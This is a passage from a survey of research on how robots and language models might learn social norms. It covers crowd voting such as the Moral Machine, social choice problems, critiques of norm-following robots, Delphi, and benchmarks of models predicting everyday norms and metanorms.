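Another objection is that data about what people think could dominate the loop and make it reproduce public opinion. Awad and colleagues give the example of a German commission on self-driving cars, which prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom a car should save, although surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A program that favoured the young would match more of the survey answers than one that followed the commission, so researchers who judged programs by this measure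 would discard the commission's principle.

Under the plan, researchers may revise the judgments instead of the principle, and accuracy is only one of several measures that Awad and colleagues suggest. Researchers can also inform the public. Most people don't know how unpleasant kidney dialysis is, for example, and might judge differently if they did. Researchers could also program a machine with what people would believe if they were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. Awad and colleagues also suggest starting with human judgment and then improving it to meet ethical standards.

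These answers show that the data needn't dominate, but they don't explain how to decide when a judgment is biased. If the residents in the lounge agreed that the robot should serve frail people before those who arrived earlier, the researchers would probably change their first-come, first-served principle to allow for this. If the residents also agreed that an unpopular man should always get his tea last, the researchers would probably keep the principle and reject the judgment. The two conflicts look the same in the data, but the researchers treat them differently because they already believe that frailty is a good reason to change the order and unpopularity isn't.

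In the kidney research that Awad and colleagues describe as promising, the public also helps identify which features are irrelevant. People name race as one of these, but in a society where they thought race relevant, someone would have to overrule them on other grounds. Awad and colleagues suggest that political philosophy could help when people disagree about what is acceptable, but they leave this largely outside their plan. They also acknowledge that most of the researchers likely to run the loop come from rich Western countries, and that the practical steps still have to be worked out.

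### Authorship, money and training

Joint authorship has become common in parts of the field. Fleres's co-authors include an anthropologist and a roboticist, and Earp and his colleagues' paper on relational norms has dozens of authors from several fields. A long list of authors is stronger evidence that people could agree on a text than that they could agree on a design, where a team has to choose one waiting time or one order of service.

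Funding has been uneven. The US Navy put millions of dollars into the research on moral competence, while Fleres paid for his travel between laboratories with an Erasmus grant. Stenseke had support from a Swedish programme for the humanities and social sciences linked to a larger one on AI and autonomous systems. Because engineers don't pay the salary of a philosopher with separate funding like this, the philosopher may find it easier to tell them that they shouldn't build something.

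Awad and colleagues call for grants, workshops and new programmes to produce scholars who are "computationally skilled, empirically informed, theoretically sophisticated, and ethically sensitive". Few people will ever be good at all four, and a more modest aim would be for specialists to learn enough to question each other's work. Torras teaches a university course on ethics in social robotics and offers the materials free, so other engineering departments could start a similar course cheaply. Philosophers, in turn, need some practical experience of robots. Fleres found that the daily work of a robotics laboratory contrasted strongly with the fantastical accounts in the media and in many academic papers.

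## Whose norms a machine should follow: political theory and sociology

The teams described so far mostly tried to find out what people expect of a robot. But people in the same building can expect different things, and when they do, somebody has to decide whose expectations the robot will follow. Political theorists have long studied how a group can make such decisions fairly, and sociologists have studied why communities keep norms that many of their members dislike. The best-known attempt to let the public decide how a machine should behave began with a website about car crashes.

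### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose what it should do. In one scenario, the car could either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

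Visitors judged 13 scenarios per session. One was entirely random, and each of the others focused on sex, age, fitness, social status, species or the number of victims. The program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether passengers were at risk and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, so the researchers could separate the effect of each feature. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

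Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by the similarity of their answers, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Participants in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

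Some national differences correlate with social conditions. Participants from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they often see people break rules without punishment. In countries with more economic inequality, participants distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. A car that followed local opinion would therefore favour the rich most in the countries where they already have the greatest advantage.

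The participants volunteered and don't represent their countries' populations, so the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. The scenarios also assume that the car can identify everyone's age and status and predict exactly who will die.

Crash dilemmas reveal little about everyday norms. Visitors to the Moral Machine site give their own opinions, but in Bicchieri's account a social norm depends on what people believe others expect. Nobody in the scenarios can wait, apologise or ask, and few cultures have a custom about whom a driver should hit. Awad and colleagues argue that people should agree in advance on how to settle such cases, however rare they are. That may be a good reason to study crashes, but a country's answers needn't predict how its people queue or greet each other. The scenarios with jaywalkers come closest to everyday norms, because they show how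 harshly people treat someone who breaks a common rule.

### Letting a machine take a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used some of these data to build a program that makes the decisions. They reasoned that ethicists have argued over principles for centuries without agreeing, so a machine could combine people's opinions instead. Their method has four steps:

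1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers had about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences from these choices.
3. Combine all the models into one summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to choose an outcome.

The vote is a last resort, for cases in which the car can't avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what to do.

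The program describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of women who would die. A person's model is a list of weights, one for each feature. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to score the outcome. If two outcomes have equal scores, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. If one scores a point more, the model predicts that the person will choose it about 84% of the time.

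*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) illustrates such weights with two voters. One gives a positive weight to sacrificing pedestrians, and the other gives it a negative weight because she would rather sacrifice passengers. Both give a negative weight to the number of deaths because they prefer fewer deaths.

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights to obtain the summary model. They did this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million models. They also proved that nearly all common voting rules, if applied to the summary model, would make the highest-scoring outcome a winner, so it seems unnecessary to choose among those rules.

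The summary model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changes the outcome, but the individual models could still be wrong. The researchers had only about 14 choices per person, which they acknowledge may be too few. In a simulation with fewer features and 30 choices per person, the learned models picked the correct collective winner 84.3% of the time.

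Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one. It also criticises the choice of features in the Moral Machine, because leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice by the designers. The resulting system neither describes the culture accurately nor rests on an ethical principle.

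### A vote that goes round in circles

The crying visitor in the hospital corridor shows why combining opinions is difficult. The robot can wait, call a nurse, or ask her to move. In this invented example, nurses, relatives and patients each vote as one group, scoring every option from 0 to 10.

| Group | Ask her to move | Wait | Call a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Relatives | 0 | 10 | 2 |
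| Patients | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5.3 | 4 |

If the groups vote on two options at a time, nurses and patients choose asking over waiting, nurses and relatives choose waiting over calling a nurse, and relatives and patients choose calling a nurse over asking. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so whatever the robot does, two of the three groups would rather it did something else.

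If the ward holds two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between asking and waiting, asking wins but then loses to calling a nurse. If the first vote is between waiting and calling, waiting wins but then loses to asking. Whoever chooses the order can get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

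The Marquis de Condorcet studied such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about ways of turning individual rankings into a collective one. With at least two voters and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent collective ranking, without cycles.
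- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter determines every result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't make voting worthless, but it does mean that somebody has to decide which condition to give up.

The program for self-driving cars avoids cycles because it averages scores instead of combining rankings, and averages can always be ordered from highest to lowest. On the ward, asking her to move has the highest average, so the robot would do that. The calculation assumes that a 10 from a nurse means the same as a 10 from a relative. If the relatives had given calling a nurse 9 points instead of 2, it would have had the highest average, 6.3, even though they would still have ranked the options in the same order.

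In Noothigattu and colleagues' model, consistent choices lead to larger weights, although the researchers didn't ask people how strongly they felt. Someone who follows a simple rule without exception can therefore have more influence on the average than someone who hesitates, and thoughtful people may be among those who hesitate.

### Whose views, measured how, combined how

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't escape ethical decisions by handing them to society, because society has no single collective view. Before a machine can follow one, its designers have to settle three matters:

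- Standing: whose values count?
- Measurement: how does the machine find out what those values are?
- Aggregation: how does it combine them?

Designers can't "let the AI figure it out" when the questions are whose views count and how to combine them, because any process for answering these questions already needs a set of voters and a way of counting. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, since women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

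Baum illustrates standing with ordinary driving rather than a crash. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers may go fast, which saves them time but uses more energy and pollutes everyone else's air. One study found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency by 13%. Everyone outside the car has an interest in how it drives, but it learns only from its passengers. Children and future generations have even less say, and Baum also discusses whether animals, or the AI itself, should count. With Microsoft's chatbot Tay, anyone on Twitter who wrote to it in effect had standing.

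On the ward, the result could depend on standing, or who gets a vote. If the hospital porters also got a vote and agreed with the nurses, asking would beat waiting by three votes to one and tie with calling a nurse. The cycle would disappear, and asking would be the only option that doesn't lose to another. No technical test can show whether porters should count. If they count because they use the corridor all day, the cleaners should count too.

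How designers measure people's values is just as political. Baum contrasts machines that learn from people's behaviour with a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. A robot that learned from busy nurses might squeeze past the visitor, but the same nurses might, on reflection, prefer it to wait. To choose between these methods, designers have to decide whether people's habits or their considered opinions have more authority. The timing of a survey matters too, because a daytime survey misses the night shift.

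On the ward, different ways of aggregating the same opinions gave different groups what they wanted. Strong feelings carry extra weight in an average but not in a majority vote.

Some designers favour social choice because they think it unfair to impose their own values on everyone else, and Baum suspects that others would rather not think about ethics. He concludes that both reasons are weaker than they seem, but admits that designers who program in a fixed ethical theory face similar questions about whose interests count. A designer who chooses a voting procedure also usually has less control over the result than one who chooses the result directly. This is a decent argument for voting, provided the designer doesn't first test several procedures to see what result each gives.

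### Seven troubles with following norms

Even if the people on a ward could agree on its norms, a robot might do harm by following them. Two philosophers have drawn on sociology and political theory to list seven problems with norm-compliant robots. They complain that researchers generally equate norms with good behaviour. The problems are real, though the complaint is a little unfair to Malle and Scheutz, who didn't claim that the norms people hold are the right ones.

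The philosophers call the simplest one norm bias. The people who compile a robot's list of norms are used to their own group's way of doing things and may not know that other groups do them differently. A receptionist robot in western Europe might politely ask visitors to uncover their faces, because its designers thought of scarves and sunglasses, and so insult a Muslim woman. (The philosophers' example is a hijab, but a hijab leaves the face visible, so a niqab fits better.)

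A more representative panel of experts could reduce this bias but would still be deciding for other people. This is paternalism, which liberal theorists reject because adults are entitled to make their own choices, even bad ones, as long as they don't harm others. For example, a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word makes its users follow a rule of politeness that somebody else chose.

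Letting users vote risks the tyranny of the majority, which Alexis de Tocqueville saw as a danger of democracy. If 51% of users want the robot to follow a norm, the other 49% have to live with it. In many earlier societies, a majority would have voted for racial segregation or against women's suffrage. Averaging opinions doesn't solve this. If 60% of a care home's residents want music in the lounge and 40% want silence just as strongly, the average favours music every day. Taking turns would give the minority silence two days in five.

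Pluralistic ignorance means that people follow a norm because each wrongly thinks the others support it, as the landlords in the 1972 study did. Psychologists found that many American students disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought they were alone in disliking it. If a robot learns such a norm from what people say or do in public, the robot becomes one more apparent supporter, and those who privately disagree have even less reason to speak up.

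People may also keep following a norm after they have openly agreed to drop it, because changing a habit takes effort. The sociologist Allan Johnson called such habits paths of least resistance. In an office where everyone believes in equality, staff may still listen more attentively to a man's voice. They might recommend a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female one for a robot that helps people. A robot with the opposite voice might annoy them, and they might not realise why.

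Norms also become outdated, sometimes within weeks, as when many Europeans stopped shaking hands in 2020. A robot with a fixed list of norms would have kept offering its hand, but a robot that updates its list also has trouble, because the first people to abandon a norm look the same as people who are breaking it. Some have proposed training robots on children's stories, which may also teach them the manners of twenty years ago.

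Finally, robots can change norms. Voice assistants work best with blunt commands, and some researchers report that regular users become curt with people as well. A robot could change norms even if it followed all the existing ones. If it behaves like a good nurse but can't give medicine, patients have to learn when not to rely on it, and people may gradually come to accept care from a machine as good enough.

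The philosophers recommend that roboticists read the relevant sociology and political theory, keep robots' norms up to date, and involve users in the design, including people from marginalised groups. In discussions, researchers could ask people whether they endorse a norm or only follow it because others expect them to. This could help counter pluralistic ignorance, though people who hide their opinions from colleagues will probably hide them in a focus group too. An anonymous survey, with the results posted in the staff room, might work better.

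Some remedies also conflict. To protect a minority, someone has to overrule the majority, which may reasonably call this paternalism. Constitutions deal with this by listing a few rights that no vote can remove. A hospital could set similar limits on what each ward may decide.

### Which troubles would the numbers reveal?

The psychologists' graded model gives each norm a prevalence and a strength of demand from −1 to +1. A robot that used it could detect some of these problems but not others.

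| Trouble | Could the model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Norm bias | Yes, if researchers record each group separately |
| Paternalism | No, because the numbers don't show who chose them |
| Tyranny of the majority | Partly, because prevalence shows a split but not who loses |
| Pluralistic ignorance | No, unless researchers also ask for private opinions |
| Paths of least resistance | Yes, if people do something often but disapprove of it |
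| Outdated norms | Yes, but late |
| Change caused by robots | No, unless researchers have a record from before the robot came |

Averages can hide norm bias completely. If half the people in a building think that visitors should shake hands (+0.6) and the other half think they shouldn't (−0.6), the average is 0, which means "optional" in the model, even though nobody in the building thinks it is optional.

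How quickly a robot adjusts to a changed norm depends on how much it remembers. Suppose it has seen 1,000 greetings, 900 of them with a handshake, and then everyone stops shaking hands. After 100 more greetings, its estimate of how common handshakes are is still 900 ÷ 1,100, or about 82%. The estimate falls below half only after more than 800 greetings without a handshake. A robot that counted only the last 50 greetings would adjust much sooner, but it might also abandon handshakes if people avoided them for a week because of colds.

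The model is most useful when behaviour and demand differ, as in the office where people disapprove of a habit they all have. A robot that only copied behaviour would pick up the habit. But a robot that estimates demand from people who are all mistaken about each other will produce wrong estimates with high values and narrow intervals.

### Can a robot's question weaken a norm?

The idea that robots change people's norms is partly testable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied the questions that robots ask when a command is ambiguous. If someone asks for "the cup" and the robot sees two, it asks which one. For efficiency, designers usually make robots ask such questions immediately, before the software checks whether the command is acceptable. A robot told to punch Sean might therefore ask which Sean. Even if its software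 would never let it punch anyone, the question suggests that it is willing to. If it then refuses to punch one Sean, that doesn't show it would refuse to punch the other.

In their experiment, people watched online videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. An introductory video established that a computer in the laboratory had been running someone's experiment all night. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether the robot would think it permissible to knock over one of the computers and whether they themselves would think it permissible for the robot to do so. Next, one group saw a man ask the robot to inspect the computer, and the other saw him ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos, the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

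Jackson and Williams report evidence for both of their hypotheses, that the robot's question about knocking over a computer gave people a false idea of its intentions and that it weakened their own norm against the act in that setting. In preliminary work, where participants only read such dialogues, the data were about a thousand times more likely if the robot's question weakened people's norms than if it didn't.

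However, the two groups saw different commands as well as different questions. A man who calmly tells a robot to knock over a computer may himself suggest that this is acceptable, perhaps because the computer is broken or belongs to him. A third group could see him give the same command and the robot refuse or say nothing, which could show how much of the effect comes from the robot. Participants also judged what the robot may do, not what people may do, and answered right after the video. The experiment is good evidence that a careless question can mislead people, but weaker evidence that robots erode human morality.

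The remedy in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) is fairly simple. The robot checks whether each possible meaning of a command is morally acceptable before it answers. If punching either Sean is wrong, the robot has no reason to ask which one is meant and can refuse straight away.

A robot that ignores social norms also does harm, so these troubles don't show that robots should stay out of norms altogether. The philosophers who listed the seven troubles give the example of a companion robot that answers cheerfully when a patient tells it she has received terrible news, and they don't want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. A machine without the ward's norms follows its manufacturer's default settings, which are harder for the ward to notice and change.

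### How much political science has taken part

Researchers still disagree about how far collective choice can settle such questions. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish two kinds of aggregation. Moral aggregation combines different moral considerations, such as a patient's pain and a visitor's grief, while social aggregation combines the views of different people. They say machine ethicists typically use moral aggregation, while researchers who try to align AI with human values tend to rely on social aggregation, often without saying so. They argue that social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. For example, if a ward's average answer is that the robot should wait 40 seconds, each person has already weighed pain against grief in private, and nobody can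 inspect their reasons.

People also have a motive to influence a collective choice. Seth Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how someone could bias a machine that follows society's values. The most extreme methods change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or genocide. On a ward, a manager who wanted faster deliveries could tell the staff to praise the robot whenever it hurried. Since ordinary persuasion also changes people's values, Baum thinks ethicists must first distinguish good influence from bad, and institutions must then enforce the distinction.

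Some of the researchers behind the voting program worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food to hundreds of organisations. They gave a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees a direct say in who should get the food. Many of these voters compared as many as 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This is a better example for a hospital ward than the Moral Machine, because the voters knew the work and had to live with the results. But deciding who should get food is more a question of fair distribution than of manners.

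Political scientists have played a small part in the work described here. The Moral Machine article, the voting program paper and the plan for computational ethics list no affiliations with political science departments. In that plan, Awad and colleagues describe AI ethics as connecting philosophy, computer science, law and economics, and want to add cognitive science. Ideas from political theory have reached the field mainly through economists and computer scientists who study voting rules, and through philosophers who read Tocqueville and Mill.

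Researchers know more about counting votes than about the institutions around a vote. A hospital ward governing its robot would need to know who may propose a new norm, how a patient can appeal against one, and when old decisions expire. Political scientists have studied such arrangements in parliaments, courts and housing cooperatives. A ward could try some of them with a committee of five people and a robot whose settings the committee may change.

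## Learning norms from text: from Delphi to today's language models

The methods described so far all need people to supply the norms, through surveys, votes or committees. But people have also written a great deal about how to behave, in advice columns, novels and internet arguments, and a machine might learn much of what it needs from these texts. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed a similar approach, in which a program would search the web for what people consider acceptable. Neural networks trained on text made the idea practical about fifteen years later.

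### Delphi

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a judgment. It returned "It's rude" for "mowing the lawn late at night", but "It's okay" when "if you live in the middle of nowhere" was added. It labeled speaking loudly in a library rude, but okay if the library was on fire, and rude again if the speaker had lied about the fire.

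To train Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) built the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples, from five existing collections of moral judgments. Nearly nine-tenths of the examples come from Social Chemistry, whose creators took everyday situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a set of short stories. Online workers then wrote rules of thumb about the situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at 5am.

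The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples come from far fewer separate human judgments, because Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules of thumb. The researchers made more examples from these rules by turning statements into questions and by adding or removing details of the situation. They also reversed rules to get false statements, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", so that Delphi would learn to reject them.

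Delphi agreed with the online workers on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general language model of the time. The test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, so the figure measures how well Delphi predicts that group's opinions about that kind of situation. One collection also excluded divisive questions, such as mercy killing, by design.

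Social Chemistry has a label for the cultural pressure behind each rule, but the researchers didn't use it to train Delphi. Delphi's wording sometimes gave a hint of how strong a norm is, since "you shouldn't" is firmer than "it's rude", but its answers didn't show how many people follow the norm.

### What users and critics found

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and users soon found strange answers. The New York Times reported that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil, who had worked with Malle and Scheutz on networks of norms, asked whether he should kill one person to save others. The answer was yes for 100 others and no for 101. Some users also found racial bias. Delphi rated a white man walking towards them at night as okay, but a black man doing the same as "concerning".

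Within weeks, Zeerak Talat and colleagues, some of them linguists, published a response, *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They objected that combining a crowd's opinions doesn't produce an ethical judgment, and that Delphi is in effect prescriptive even though its creators called it descriptive.

Jiang and colleagues answered such objections in a revised version of their paper, which added the philosopher Regina Rini as an author. They gave two reasons for having machines learn from examples instead of principles. People have not agreed on general moral principles, so scientists who programmed some in would be imposing their own. Machines also couldn't reliably apply an abstract instruction to a complicated situation. The second reason is much weaker now that language models follow written instructions fairly well. In the study of pedestrians and cars, for example, all five models coordinated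 better when the prompt contained three principles.

In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues trace the method to a 1951 article in which John Rawls proposed looking for principles in the patterns of many people's judgments. Rawls wanted these judgments to come from competent and impartial people, though, while Delphi's creators inherited the opinions of whichever online workers had accepted the task. By 1971 Rawls had added that principles of justice must correct what people believe. Jiang and colleagues agree, and concede that a model trained on opinions alone will pick up prejudices that the workers share. To counter racism and sexism, they included a collection of offensive posts labelled as bad. Few people would object to this, but it means the researchers put some of their own principles into the system.

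Their main defence is that Delphi only describes what people think and doesn't prescribe anything. This distinction is clear to a researcher, but a user who asks whether she may skip a funeral and gets the answer "It's wrong" has received advice. "Most of the people we asked would disapprove" would have been more accurate, and more useful for a robot.

### Predicting the average American

Delphi needed special training, but later general-purpose models can predict many everyday norms without it. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared four such models with people. They paired 37 behaviours, such as crying, whistling and bringing a dog, with 15 situations, such as on a bus or at a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. By coincidence, 555 Americans took part, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely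 inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

The models had to estimate the average rating for every scenario. The researchers asked each model five times and averaged the answers, then calculated its mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its estimates and the participants' average ratings. In one of its worst results, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, while the participants' average was 6.43, an error of 3.70. Its mean error over all scenarios was 0.68, smaller than that of any participant.

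| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could only give whole numbers.

The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between any two models' errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points too low, although it is about the most polite way to talk there. They all rated kissing at the cinema too high, perhaps because writers mention the couples who kiss more often than the people they bother. Three of the four rated reading in church far too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns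 and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private and possibly disruptive activity.

The researchers think these shared errors may show the limits of what a system can learn from text without experience of the places described. This is possible, but GPT-5 rated reading in church too high, so at least that error isn't a fixed limit. "Read in church" is also ambiguous, and a prompt that mentioned a hymn book might have corrected the error.

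### Why beating individuals is not enough

A model can easily outperform people when both are scored against the average of the people's ratings. Suppose ten people rate whistling in a lift, and five give it 3 and five give it 7. The average is 5, a rating nobody gave. A model that answers 5 has no error, while every person is off by 2.

The models and the participants also had different tasks, since the models predicted the average rating while participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared standard rather than a personal taste. This is plausible for shouting in church, but it fails when people misjudge each other, as the nurses did about the waiting robot. A model could perfectly predict the average of the nurses' own ratings and still miss the norm they live under.

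In a fairer comparison, people would also predict the average, as the researchers recommend. Even if the models did better, that would show only that they can estimate approval when a prompt names the behaviour and the place. A robot must first work out where it is and what people are doing, then decide how to act.

### Ninety societies that look too similar

Three of the same researchers then tested whether models can also predict how norms differ between societies. They used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

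They measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. In an invented example, three societies rate eating on a bus at +1, 0 and −1. A model that estimates +0.5, 0 and −0.5 puts the societies in the right order but halves the differences. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 also halves the differences, and it reverses the order.

The four models underestimated the differences between societies, putting them at 43% to 49% of their measured size. They also predicted poorly how societies differ. Across societies, their estimates correlated with survey results at an average of only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Correcting for random noise raised this to 0.26 to 0.40. Within a single society, the models predicted well which scenarios people find more or less appropriate, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, so they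 seem to have learned mainly what societies have in common.

GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate for behaviours that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over such behaviours. For a robot in an office or on a hospital ward, norms about talking and phone calls matter more than norms about kissing.

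Writing prompts in the local language only partly solved the problem when the researchers tried it for 16 societies. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the differences became larger, though still too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were an especially good test because participants in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

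When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. These estimates were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A designer who forgets to specify a country would therefore get the model's estimate of American norms, which is an unintended form of norm bias.

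The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of each society's participants were students. But students gave almost the same ratings as the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. The researchers can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

Newer models may do better. Eriksson and colleagues already had access to some when they wrote their paper, and used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 to help prepare it. But newer models don't always improve. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both size and pattern, though the two ran with different settings. There is also far more text about countries than about any single hospital ward, so models that have trouble with Algeria are unlikely to predict correctly what the nurses on one ward expect.

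### Too ready to punish

People also have expectations, called metanorms, about what happens after someone breaks a norm, such as whether a bystander should confront a queue-jumper or look away. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on metanorms. They had 871 Americans each judge three of 450 norm violations from Social Chemistry, the collection that supplied most of Delphi's training data. Participants said how the offender and various onlookers would feel, what the onlookers would do, and what they should do.

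Their answers depended greatly on how close the onlooker was to the offender.

| Onlooker | Would do nothing | Would confront the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller ones that anyone can download. They predicted more gossip and more confrontation than people did. Some of the smaller models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. Asked what onlookers should do, the models moved from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint. Most of the models shifted towards inaction for strangers, but not enough to match people.

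The models also left out some of the onlookers' gentler reactions. People expected family and close friends to feel some shame or guilt themselves in about 19% of cases, while the models' answers included these feelings in 4% to 11%. A mother who is ashamed of her son's behaviour may apologise for him or speak to him at home, and a model that predicts only anger from her would miss this.

A single accuracy score can hide important differences between models. For strangers' reactions, Claude had a precision of 0.80, which means that 80% of the reactions it predicted were ones people also expected. Its recall was 0.73, so it found 73% of the reactions people expected. Llama 4 Scout had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

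F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This comes to 0.76 for Claude and 0.80 for Llama. The scores are similar, but a robot based on Llama would identify far more occasions for strangers to get involved.

Rai and colleagues suggest that outrage may be more common in the training text than everyday tolerance, because tolerance gives people less to write about. They also think companies may have trained their models to condemn bad behaviour openly. However, their benchmark is based on people's predictions rather than their actual behaviour, and they note that people tend to overestimate punishment too. If so, the models are even further from reality than the comparison suggests. Some scenarios had only three raters, so the results for individual cases are less reliable than the overall pattern.

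A robot with this bias might reprimand a visitor for eating in a corridor where no nurse would have objected. The reprimand would probably cause more offence than the eating, especially if Malle and Scheutz are right that people will see robots as low in status.

### Stories, comic strips and video

A robot sees a situation instead of reading a description of it, so researchers have also tested models that accept images. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, used five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. They wrote six stories for each norm with the help of GPT-4o. In two, somebody follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, somebody breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, which involves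 a metanorm, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who did nothing. GPT-4o then turned each story into a four-panel comic strip.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-2.5VL, InternVL3 and Llama 4 Maverick each answered eight questions about every story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone was scolded. On average, they answered 95.33% of the questions correctly from text and 83.58% from comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%, or 3 and 18 mistakes out of 240 answers in each format. Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.66%. All five models had the most trouble with metanorms, for which the median accuracy was 75%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations.

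These percentages are less impressive than they look. Six of the eight questions required a yes or a no, and the right answer was "no" in 25 of 36 cases per norm. A program that always answered "no" would therefore get 69% of these questions right. Two of the authors also decided which answers were correct, although outside evaluators checked two of the five norms and nearly always agreed. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had produced the material. It still came first when the researchers had a different program draw the littering strips, but GPT-4o had written the stories for those strips too.

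A comic strip is also easier to interpret than a real room, because its designer leaves out everything irrelevant. EgoNormia, a benchmark from 2025, comes closer to a robot's situation by testing models on norms in first-person video. A robot must also notice by itself when a norm becomes relevant, because nobody prompts it with eight questions.

For harder cases, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest having several models vote on the answer. This would help with random mistakes, but not with mistakes the models share. All four models that Strimling and colleagues tested rated mumbling at the cinema too low, so a vote among them would have repeated the mistake.

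### Rude answers in conversation

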